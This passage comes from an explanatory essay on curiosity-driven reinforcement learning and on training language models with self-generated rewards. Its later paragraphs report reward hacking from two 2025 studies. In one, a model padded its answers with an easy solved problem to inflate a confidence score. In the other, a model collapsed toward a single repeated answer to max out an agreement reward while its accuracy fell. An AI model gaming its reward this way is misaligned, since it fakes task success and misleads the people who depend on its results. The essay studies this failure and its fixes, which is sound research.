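The adjusted agent made this gain without doing worse in games that need exploration. In the games where curiosity helps most, it averaged 436 and the best version with a constant weight averaged 427, a difference well within the margin of error. An adaptation of the separate policies that Schäfer and colleagues proposed scored only 1.5 in those games. That method keeps the exploring policy close to the task policy, which helps little when the task policy has not found any reward.

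The results were less consistent when the researchers replaced random network distillation with a reward for prediction errors, the kind most vulnerable to noise. They had not retuned the method for the new reward, so retuning may fix this. More fundamentally, the comparison can reveal a distraction only if the task-only policy earns more task reward. If neither policy has earned any, their returns are equal and the weight does not change, no matter how long the agent has been watching the dots.

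### When there is no task reward to protect

All these protections need a task reward. If that reward is zero everywhere, every policy is equally good for the task, so a guarantee to preserve the best policies does not rule out any policy. Some recent methods for training language models come close to this, because they train the model on questions without providing the answers and derive its reward from its own output.

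The model earns this self-generated reward by being confident or by agreeing with itself, and neither becomes less rewarding with repetition. The playroom's reward, by contrast, comes from salient events and shrinks as the agent habituates to them.

In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), Zhao and colleagues rewarded a model for confidence, measured by how far its predictions for each next word were from giving every word equal probability. The model did about as well on mathematics tests as one trained with correct answers, and better on tests of writing code. When a frozen copy of the original model measured confidence, the model being trained learned to raise its score by ending its answer with an easy problem it had already solved. This did not happen when the measure changed along with the model, so the moving reward was safer in this case.

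In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat and colleagues (2025) had a model answer the same question many times and rewarded each answer that matched the most common one. If 10 of 16 attempts gave 42, those 10 earned 1 and the other 6 earned 0. This helps as long as the most common answer is usually right. At first the model improved nearly as much as it would have if it had been rewarded for correct answers.

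A model rewarded for agreeing with its own most common answer can earn the full reward by answering "1" to every question. With longer training, the model moved toward giving the same answer to every question, and its reward approached the maximum while its accuracy collapsed. The researchers could prevent this by stopping training early, or by taking the most common answers from an earlier version of the model and keeping them fixed. Because the fixed answers vary from question to question, the model can no longer earn the full reward by repeating one answer.

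The collapse seems closer to the example of the boat in the lagoon than to that of the light switch, because a language model that repeats an answer makes that answer more common and the reward for giving it more certain.
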